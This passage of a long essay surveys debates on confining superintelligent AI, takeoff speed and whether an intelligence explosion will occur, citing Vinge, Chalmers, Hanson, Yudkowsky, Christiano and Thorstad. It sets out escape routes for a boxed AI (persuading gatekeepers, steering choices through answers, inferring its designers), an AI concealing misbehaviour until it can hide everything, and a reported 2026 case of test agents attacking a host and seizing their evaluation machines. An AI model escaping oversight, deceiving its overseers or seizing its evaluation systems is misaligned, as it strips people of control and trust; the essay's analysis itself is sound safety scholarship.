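Vinge took this view in a 1993 essay, in reply to Eric Drexler's proposal that people confine superhuman machines and use their results. Drexler agreed with him that such machines would arrive soon and would threaten the human status quo, but thought rules or physical barriers could make them safe to use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a longer version of the essay, Vinge described Drexler's proposal as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". He considered confinement "intrinsically impractical", which, if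 true, rules out even well-designed confinement.

Vinge argues from a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with only a limited data link to the outside, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that you would find a way out within a few years of your time. A year of your thought would take about 32 seconds of theirs, and five years would take less than three minutes. During one of their eight-hour working days, you would have about nine hundred years to think. Vinge guessed that such a mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years.

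These numbers are less decisive than they look, because the masters still send messages at their own pace. If they send one a minute, the prisoner waits almost two years of its own time for each, and in five years it receives two or three. It has plenty of time to think about its masters but very little information about them. That hardly matters if it can solve the problem by reasoning alone, as a mathematician might, but it matters a lot if it has to try something and see what happens, since the outside world responds no faster than before.

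Speed also doesn't help a mind solve problems that are beyond it. Vinge's own example of the speeded-up dog supports this. A dog shut in a house with a combination lock on the door would not work out the combination even if it had centuries to do so. A person would get out because people understand houses. So the thought experiment depends on the assumption that the box has a flaw that a mind of human quality could eventually find. This is a reasonable assumption about anything complicated that people have built, but it isn't certain.

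The assumption would matter less if the AI also thought better. In the longer essay, Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might achieve something different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. He thought most speculation about superintelligence focused too much on fast minds and too little on profoundly different ones. On his view, the prisoner in the house is therefore the easy case. A prisoner who thinks better than we do is harder to argue about, since nobody can imagine having a better mind than their own.

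The hard case for confinement, a mind much more intelligent than a human one and not merely faster, may never arise. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was unsure that such a mind was possible, according to the economist Robin Hanson's post *Hutter on Singularity*. Chalmers thinks that enough speed would have nearly the same effect. He imagines a being that does in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. He suggests it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. But that takes a speedup of about 158 million as well as the equivalent of hundreds of minds, and people could partly control the speed, because a mind that runs on a computer can run no faster than the computer allows. If its keepers ran it at human speed, it would have no more time to think than they do, but its results would take correspondingly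 longer to arrive.

Drexler's proposal also included rules built into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines. The same argument applies to a box. If one company's system has to wait a week for people to check each result while a rival's acts at once, the cautious company will fall behind.

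Chalmers raised a similar worry about the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", a system that would stop others from building anything more intelligent until people understood the risks. He argued that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary one of equal intelligence, so somebody would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary system before it was ready. Such objections concern politics more than intelligence. If every developer had to use a box, none would lose customers by doing so. Vinge did not expect that to happen, because he thought a government that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

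In the longer essay, the prisoner gets free by giving the masters "helpful advice." Drexler wanted people to get advice from the machine, so Vinge's objection concerns the purpose of the confined machine more than the strength of its confinement.

### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers examined this difficulty by describing the strictest box he could and asking whether it would hold. He noted that a robot shares the physical world with people, so it might compete with them for space and energy, and could injure them. A system in a simulated world inside a computer could do neither directly. It could act freely there and even design its own successors, while people studied its behaviour in many different environments and decided whether to give it access to the real world.

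Ideally, the laws of the simulated world would ensure that no action inside it could let anything out. Chalmers contrasts this with the film *The Matrix*, in which people can leave a simulation by taking a red pill. In principle, a whole intelligence explosion, up to an AI++, could take place inside a sealed world. Chalmers calls this a leakproof singularity and concludes that it is "impossible, or at least pointless".

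On this view, confinement would fail because people want to observe the simulated world, and observing it lets out information that affects what they do. If they never observe it, they can't learn whether the systems are benign or benefit from the systems' discoveries.

Any system that gives useful answers has some influence over the world, because an answer is useful only if it can change what people do. This holds even for the narrowest possible channel, in which the system can answer only yes or no. Suppose people ask it whether to build a certain machine. They have no need to ask if they would build the machine whatever the answer, but if they would build it only after a yes, the system decides whether it gets built. Ten such questions would let the system choose among 1,024 combinations of decisions.

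This part of the argument is close to a matter of logic, but a system could have influence without escaping. If all 1,024 combinations were harmless, its influence would be harmless too. To reach his conclusion, Chalmers also needs the claim that a superintelligence could turn almost any influence into release. His reason is that people would decide whether to release it. They would presumably keep some means of giving the system more access, because many of the benefits of a very intelligent AI might depend on it. A superintelligence that understood human psychology well enough could work out what would lead them to use it. Chalmers doesn't think this requires a conversation, since a system that knew about its observers could affect them simply by how it behaved. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that even a human, Yudkowsky, often persuaded human gatekeepers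 to release him when he played a confined AI in experiments.

So information must not pass inwards either. Chalmers says that people who wanted a leakproof world should not communicate with the systems in it or give them any information about human beings. Today's language models would fail this condition because they learn from human writing. But even a system trained on no human writing would live in a world that people had designed, and might draw conclusions from the design. Chalmers jokes about an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who would search their world for evidence of their creators' weaknesses. He adds that an AI++ might plan for the possibility that somebody had designed its world, even if it found no evidence of this.

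He therefore calls the leakproof singularity an unattainable ideal and says that a superintelligence that wanted to escape "almost certainly will". Nobody can test this judgement about how far intelligence can go. It is persuasive for a system that knows a lot about people, but less so for one that knows nothing about them. Intelligence cannot make up for all missing information, and such a system would have to guess which of countless possible creators had made it.

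But a system kept ignorant of people cannot show how it would treat them, a drawback that Chalmers does not discuss. Adding simulated humans to its world as a test would give it the information its operators had meant to keep from it. The writer Gwern raised a practical objection in a comment on a blog post about the idea, doubting that anyone could leave such a world alone, because one complex enough to produce an AI would need constant data and attention from its operators.

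In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues went further and argued that strict containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can calculate. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy pointed out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), however, that their proof holds only for arbitrary programs.

Yampolskiy also quotes a statement that researchers seem to agree that nobody can maintain confinement, with Chalmers as the example. That overstates the agreement, because Chalmers rejected a perfect seal and a box for superintelligence but recommended virtual worlds for earlier systems in the same paper.

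### The talk and the paper

Chalmers seems to have been more optimistic when he presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009) summarized his advice as four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. Wood, who was in the audience, got the impression that people could control the effects of an intelligence explosion this way. He quotes Chalmers as saying the key was to prevent information "from leaking in".

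The simulated world was meant to produce AI as well as hold it. Chalmers told the audience that simulated evolution was the most plausible route to AI beyond the human level. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) describes a plan to adjust the world so that it favoured "pro-human" traits and drove anti-human ones to extinction. According to The New Atlantis, people would monitor intelligences as they appeared and terminate the undesirable ones.

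The 2010 paper is more doubtful about each part of this plan. Chalmers concedes that an AI++ would get out. He also writes that switching off a simulation might be unacceptable, because it would be "a form of genocide" if its inhabitants were conscious. He suggests leaving undesirable systems in isolation or running them more slowly. Evolution especially worries him as a source of values, since systems that evolved by maximizing their own reproduction are not particularly likely to defer to another species.

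That last doubt is the most serious for the original plan, because the box would have held the minds whose aims people were least able to shape. It is also hard to see how anyone could breed systems to be pro-human in a world without humans or any information about them.

The change may partly be one of emphasis, since the reports of the talk are listeners' summaries and may well have left out doubts that Chalmers expressed. Martin Budden, a reader of Wood's post, objected that nobody could design a leakproof simulation. Another reader replied that this was "pretty much Chalmers' point", and that a perfect seal would be pointless anyway.

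Budden also objected that caging an intelligent being was repugnant, and he thought that a mind that developed without human contact might be too alien to deal with or might regard people as its jailers. The worry about isolation has some force even if an AI would not feel resentment. If contact with people helps a system acquire acceptable aims, isolation could make its aims worse while people were trying to find out what they were.

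### An explosion that nobody could follow

Hutter raised a different problem in 2012, in response to Chalmers's paper. He considered an intelligence explosion in a virtual society and doubted that outside observers could make sense of it as it accelerated. If he was right, people could confine the society perfectly and still be unable to study it, which was their reason for confining it.

Suppose one inhabitant, thinking a million times faster than a human, keeps a diary of a thousand words a day. It writes a year's worth, 365,000 words, in 32 seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 24 hours to read them, during which the inhabitant writes more than 2,700 further years of entries. The observers could slow the simulation down until they could keep up, but then the society would run at human speed and they would no longer be watching an intelligence explosion. Slowing it down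 also would not help if the ideas themselves were too difficult, just as a child can't understand a physics paper by reading it slowly. People could ask another AI system to summarize what was happening, but they would need a reason to trust that system.

Chalmers agreed only in part. He thought even an intelligence explosion that stayed within a virtual world would probably have effects outside it. One that expanded outwards, he thought, might involve a brief period of interaction with people, "or alternatively, sudden death". But he accepted that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process. People could infer from the external effects that something was happening, but not whether the systems behind it were benign, which they would need to know before opening the box.

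### Confinement for a limited time

People who still defend boxing mostly accept these arguments about superintelligence but make a more limited claim. Chalmers defends the box only as a way to observe AI and AI+ systems for an initial period. He admits that it would not be foolproof even then, but thinks it is almost certainly safer than building those systems as robots.

Chalmers also expects computing demands to restrain an intelligence explosion inside a simulation. Simulating a whole physical world, or a brain down to its microphysics, takes an enormous amount of processing, and the simulated minds can run only as fast as the computer allows. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, doubts that a mind without a rich environment could undergo an intelligence explosion at all. Chalmers regards the restraint as an advantage because people could examine early systems without worrying about an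 explosion. If they liked what they found, they could allow limited communication first, and later give the systems access to the physical world and to their own code.

Confining a superintelligence for a few months is a much more modest goal than confining it forever. If a box had a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, the risk of failure would be about 2.5 percent over six months and about 92 percent over fifty years. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes the same distinction. It calls indefinite confinement impossible for an artificial general intelligence able and driven to break through most security measures, but holds that people could still benefit from a contained one "in a limited capacity". *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* reports that researchers do not regard confinement as an ideal long-term solution.

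The other part of the defence is that a box need not be the only safeguard. Chalmers sums up his advice in seven maxims, and only three of them concern the box: build AI in virtual worlds, allow no red pills and minimize input. A fourth is to go slow, and the other three concern the minds themselves. He would start with AI based on human beings if possible, since enhanced people or simulated brains would probably share basic human values. Failing that, he would give AI systems human-friendly values and make the first ones averse to creating successors.

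How much safety a box adds beyond giving a system good aims depends on how capable the system is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 10 percent chance of having bad aims, and that a system with bad aims has a 20 percent chance of getting out. The box then reduces the risk of a hostile system at large from 10 percent to 2 percent, which is well worth having. If the system is a superintelligence with a 99 percent chance of getting out, the risk falls only to 9.9 percent. Someone can therefore favour confinement for systems near the human level and expect almost nothing from it for a superintelligence.

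Anyone who makes this defence concedes that once a system is superintelligent, people's safety depends almost entirely on its aims. Confinement can therefore give people time to get the aims right, but it cannot replace doing so. The defence also requires people to notice when a system is becoming too capable to confine, and to stop its development or settle its aims before that happens. Budden remarked that one way for a simulation's keepers to learn that its inhabitants had become more intelligent than them would be for the inhabitants to escape.

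Yampolskiy would never release the system, even if people had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He thought somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. On this view, successful confinement ends with people deliberately releasing a system, and they have to base that decision on what they learned while it was still weak enough to confine.

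## The view that acceleration will be gradual and widely shared

People who argue for or against boxing tend to picture one AI system becoming far more capable than all the others. Some people who expect enormous acceleration doubt this will happen. They think many companies will improve many systems at the same time, that each will stay fairly close to its rivals, and that the effects will be obvious well before any machine could overpower everyone.

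### Hanson and the brain in a basement

Robin Hanson argued for this view in a series of blog posts in late 2008, with Yudkowsky arguing against him. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. In the live debate, Yudkowsky said he expected a small team to have a few deep insights, combine them with published research, and build an AI that could reprogram itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this scenario (the box here is only a computer). Hanson gave it a small chance and was glad somebody was working on it, but he thought the next great change would probably spread more like the Industrial Revolution had.

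Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. An investor would want very good reasons to believe in this plan. He wondered why the plan should sound more reasonable when the company is a small team of AI minds.

The closest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better if it could have traveled through time to see modern software, because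 most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Suppose that a hundred equally productive companies trade their improvements. A company that left the exchange would have to become 99 times as productive to keep up with the rest. This is a good argument that a team working alone would fall behind, but a secretive company could keep using what the others publish while publishing nothing itself, as Yudkowsky's basement team does. Hanson's argument therefore also depends on secrets leaking, which he thought they did more easily than in the past. By his account, the first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, whereas farming spread about half through farmers taking new land and half through neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution, but it needed trading partners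 and did not take over the world. This trend is encouraging, but it rests on only three cases.

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list of factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead, which included leaks, shared standards and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. He added how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work, which he thought helped explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also denied that AI projects traded much. In 2011 he said that they wrote most of their own code and resembled species, whose members share genes only with each other.

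Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this because they disagreed about what intelligence is made of. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is powerful because it has so much in it. He thought a machine in a basement would start far behind and would somehow have to acquire what people already know. Yudkowsky answered that four chimpanzees together do not have the intelligence of one human. He also argued that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple, because the human genome has only about thirty thousand genes for the whole body.

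Hanson and Yudkowsky each got something right. Language models acquire much of their ability from human writing, the sort of inheritance Hanson described, and several companies have built them. But Hanson also spoke favorably of Cyc, an attempt to build intelligence from a vast database of logically connected facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, lists Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc among the predictions that are relatively easy to judge, and the systems that succeeded mostly use general learning methods. None of this settles what would happen once an AI could do all the research itself.

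### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a definition of "gradual" that events could contradict, whereas the word alone is vague enough to fit almost any future. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

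World output has been growing by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. Bostrom reserves the word "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, so the two men use the word very differently. The research group AI Impacts, which compares the definitions, notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

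A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could still be very fast. His definition requires a four-year doubling of world output to end before the first one-year doubling begins. A hyperbolic curve whose doublings last eight years, four, two, one and so on meets this definition, because the four-year doubling ends in year 12 and the one-year doubling begins in year 14, yet the curve reaches infinity in year 16.

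The definition requires visible change before superintelligence arrives. Two worlds could both build a superintelligence in 2040. In one, output is still growing by 3 percent in 2039, while in the other, AI has already doubled the economy during the 2030s and governments have spent years dealing with the results. The second world has the slow takeoff, even though AI changes it sooner. Christiano therefore described slow takeoff as a larger impact at an earlier date.

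Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous. In his published exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he pointed out that it holds the arrival date of superintelligence fixed, while people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later. That is a fair criticism of those people, but the definition doesn't include a date, and someone can expect a slow takeoff to begin next year.

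### Does a slightly worse system come first?

Christiano's main reason is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. If so, by the time the best system arrives, the economy will already be growing very quickly and other groups will have powerful systems.

Yudkowsky accepts the first part in some sense but thinks the second does not follow from it. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. He could think of no earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

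The example Christiano takes most seriously is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are similar even though only humans build nuclear reactors. He replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every AI system useful, so they should find and exploit the intermediate stages. Yudkowsky answers that evolution did not select humans for building reactors either. A fairly small number of genes added to something like a chimpanzee produced a huge range of abilities, so he concludes that small changes with enormous effects must exist and that AI developers might come across one.

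Christiano has the better account of how companies behave, since they have every reason to sell a slightly worse system if it works. Yudkowsky has shown only that this need not be enough to prevent a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument to expect a large jump in AI beyond the extremely low rate for technologies in general, but left the question open. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

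World output can also be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.2 percent of output and quadruples every year while the rest stands still. After three years, world output is up by only about 13 percent. In the fifth year it doubles, without having first doubled over a four-year period. Christiano's definition classifies this as a fast takeoff, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout and anyone watching it closely would have had years of warning.

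Yudkowsky thinks economic output may give no warning of dangerous AI. He says designing a vaccine faster achieves little when regulators and factories cause most of the delay. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent until an AI could get around such obstacles, after which everyone would suddenly die. Even if that forecast is wrong, economic statistics could miss a dangerous ability, such as hacking.

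### Drexler's services and Altman's gentle singularity

In 2019 Eric Drexler, whose plan for confining superhuman machines Vinge had rejected in 1993, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, describes AI as a growing collection of systems rather than one agent with its own goals. Each system performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking another system's design. Services can also develop new services, so AI could speed up its own development without any single machine rewriting itself, and the collection as a whole could become superintelligent.

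Drexler's model divides Good's loop among separate systems. The designer, the tester and the thing they design can each finish a job without pursuing any further goal. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering takes a position similar in many ways, and contrasts it with the science-fiction trope of an automaton that suddenly "wakes up". The weak point of Drexler's model is demand, because customers may prefer one agent that runs a project to fifty services they have to coordinate. Enough services that call on one another might also behave like a single agent, even if nobody planned one.

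Sam Altman made an optimistic case for the gradual view in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the takeoff had started and that people soon came to treat each new wonder as routine. He considered researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research to be already an early form of recursive self-improvement. He wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. He then wanted them to make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country had too much of it.

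Altman runs a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in describing the singularity as gentle. His essay is also less gentle than its title, because he considers the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month. He calls the change gentle because people get used to new things quickly, but they can get used to a technology without being able to control it.

### What would be left to confine

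If acceleration is gradual and widely shared, nobody will face a single decision about whether to release a confined superintelligence. By the time a system is dangerous, offices, laboratories and government departments will already depend on slightly weaker versions. A developer could still isolate each new model while testing it, but would have to repeat the test with every model and keep monitoring after release.

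Having many systems also means having many boxes that could fail. If twenty companies each had a box with a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 64 percent. That is terrible news for someone who expects a single failure to end the world. On the gradual view it might be tolerable, because the escaped system would face nineteen others of similar ability, along with all the people and institutions that use them. This assumes that the other systems would help people, or at least not help the escaped system.

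Hanson trusted law to protect people. As Yudkowsky describes his position, AI systems of all kinds would do most of the world's work, and they would respect human property because the same laws protected them from one another. This would give people some safety without anyone having to know the systems' aims, but only as long as the systems could not agree on new laws that left people out.

Gradual acceleration could also make AI safer by giving people time to learn from small accidents, time that the argument for advance confinement said they might not have. Yudkowsky doubts that these small accidents would happen. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would behave until it could hide everything. Its behaviour might therefore change suddenly even if its ability improved smoothly.

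Events in July 2026 count against the strict version of this. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. The agents were evidently willing to act before they could hide everything, and people found out. Such a warning may or may not lead to action. Christiano wrote in 2018 that by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, everyone would probably already be "freaking out". Yudkowsky replied that the world had reacted to Covid by letting regulators carry on at their leisurely pace.

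When oversight has no single decisive moment, it is also hard to know when to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, but thinks it still makes sense to speak of a point of no return. While someone confining an AI at least knows when it is let out, a government that relies on AI a little more each month may pass that point without any month seeming important.

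### Gradual and still too fast

The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year. In a post on Davidson's model, the blog Astral Codex Ten compared this continuous but rapid change to Mount Everest. Each point on the mountain is only slightly higher or lower than the one a millimetre away, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

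A three-year transition leaves time for experiments, public argument and perhaps one round of legislation, but very little time to find out that the legislation was bad. Hanson told Yudkowsky during the debate that he had guessed at a far faster pace, with the economy doubling every week to month. Even with monthly doublings, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Growth that fast could overwhelm every court, parliament and regulator on Earth even if no single company were ahead. The gradual view is a forecast about who will have the power, and it gives people time to react only if the pace is also slow.

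### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano gave three public lectures and a long interview in November 2026, speaking only for himself. By then he had led safety work at the US government's AI institute and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In the lectures, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover something like a coin flip.

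Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as generally very happy with many of his past predictions, except that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Mowshowitz's own impression is that, timing aside, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

Christiano still holds much of his earlier view. He expects the danger to grow out of a process already under way, in which AI does more and more of the work of developing AI, and he expects signs beforehand. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called a surge of AI results in mathematics that October an "extremely alarming warning shot" and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He noted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends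 more on scarce computing power, but also attracts far more money.

His expectation of a long gap between the stages has held up less well. In 2018 he thought years would probably separate very powerful AI from incredibly powerful AI. He now thinks ten years of progress might fit into one, and he told Patel there was very little chance that such a quick transition would look smooth. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled within a year soon afterwards, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

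Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a slower path, gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent. They agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge, and that either one was high enough to require a serious plan.

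Christiano's plan brings him closer to the people who want safeguards ready in advance. He wants AI companies to pause further improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears, a company that saw its systems going wrong during an intelligence explosion could not safely stop, because someone else might steal the same systems and carry on. The leaks that Hanson had counted on to keep any one project from outgrowing the world could therefore also keep a project from slowing down.

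## The view that there will be no explosion

Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but all three take an intelligence explosion seriously. Others think the loop of AI improving AI will slow down long before it produces anything like a superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case for this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to produce a superintelligence.

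Thorstad rejects a strong hypothesis, that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the average person and humanity's future depends on them. Steady exponential growth could take a long time to produce such machines. Intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years it would take twenty. Most versions of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold just before the end of month 18, and then becomes infinite.

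Thorstad considers twenty years too slow for an explosion, but Chalmers allowed decades for the step to superintelligence, so he would count a doubling every two years as fast enough. Thorstad's arguments count mainly against faster explosions, which are also the ones that make it urgent to have a box ready.

### Five reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad first argues that a claim this extraordinary starts out improbable, so its defenders need a lot of evidence to make it credible. A few years of rapid growth would not be enough, because many things grow rapidly and then level off. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which hyperbolic growth made the world population infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

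This is a good warning against predicting a date by extrapolating a curve. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to level off, since population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children. The nearest equivalent for AI would be people or machines deciding not to build the next generation, which Chalmers counts as a defeater. Meeting Thorstad's demand for evidence would require measuring the self-improvement loop directly and finding that, over many rounds, each improvement makes the next one quicker.

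Thorstad next compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the ones that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad concedes that AI researchers would cope better than people with the amount there is to learn, but he thinks they would still find the remaining discoveries harder to make.

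Even so, progress need not slow when ideas become harder to find. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies put far more money and people into the work. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems would supply the extra effort. Thorstad's argument would fail if their effort grew faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. But the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself.

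A single slow step can also hold back a whole process. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects some of the slow steps to involve hardware, since people have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. Others may involve software, if today's search algorithms and neural networks are already close to the best possible. The start-up founder Matthew Barnett, whom *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes, points to shortages of data and computing power. Some steps involve other people. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, a job that may remain with humans for some time.

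This argument's arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of research into one. The limit also rises as AI takes over more of the work. If only a hundredth of the process stayed slow, the limit would be a hundredfold speedup. It is also hard to predict which steps will stay slow. Designing new algorithms seemed to be one of the safer jobs, as the Hindustan Times article notes, until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system began doing it. Negotiation or factory building may still remain slow.

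Thorstad's fourth argument is that growth uses up physical resources and eventually reaches physical limits. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to cool, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Growth must stop somewhere, but a thousandfold increase before then would still be an explosion. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thinking on far less power than a data centre uses. Companies can also buy more chips when chips improve slowly, though this is expensive. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics attribute Anthropic's recent gains to spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If they are right, companies could run out of money before they reach the physical limits.

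The last of the five arguments is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, exponential growth in computing power brought only a linear rise in ratings, and Thorstad cites a survey that found much the same in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and says that nobody has done so.

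There is now at least one candidate for such a measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take a human engineer. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's models could do tasks of a little under an hour in early 2025 and tasks of more than a working day by June 2026. That is at least three doublings in about a year and a half. Thorstad could fairly reply that task length is not intelligence, and that companies also used much more computing power over the same period. His claim that no such measure exists looks out of date, but he may still be right that each further gain takes more resources than the last. Refuting that would require showing that ability grows at least in proportion to the resources developers put in.

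### The criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything.

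People have now designed machines that can help to design their successors. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's production systems as of May 2026. This removes one weakness of the Turing example, but it doesn't show that a 10 percent better designer builds a 10 percent better successor.

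Chalmers had heard a similar complaint from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who contributed to a symposium on his paper. McDermott pointed out that if each gain is much smaller than the one before, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions require each generation to be better than the last by at least some fixed amount. That answers the formal objection but leaves open why anyone should expect such gains to continue. Chalmers argued that no single method has to keep working, because more intelligent systems would keep finding new ones. He also expressed mild disappointment that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, which Thorstad took up twelve years later. Chalmers thought the prospects for a singularity might largely depend on that thesis.

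A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences gave him a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better than every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including the teaching of teachers. The superteacher could train a better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, presumably because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and because the pupils' brains have limits. Chalmers thought a defender of the intelligence explosion could argue that AI is different. The clearest difference is that engineers can give an AI system a bigger computer, whereas a teacher cannot give pupils bigger brains.

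In response to Bostrom, Thorstad examines five reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that a given amount of effort would improve the system a lot. Three are that engineers could streamline a simulated brain, give a system more to read, or run it on better hardware. He finds these plausible but thinks their effects would be limited. For example, reading the whole Library of Congress would not obviously make a system superintelligent, since humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it. The other two reasons are that one clever insight might be enough, and that a system might suddenly make rapid progress once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope of an explosion, and would be more persuasive with evidence that such an insight was close.

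Bostrom also appeals to history. If constant effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months, each extra unit of capacity must take less effort than the last, and a system that did its own research would then grow hyperbolically. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, since the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware.

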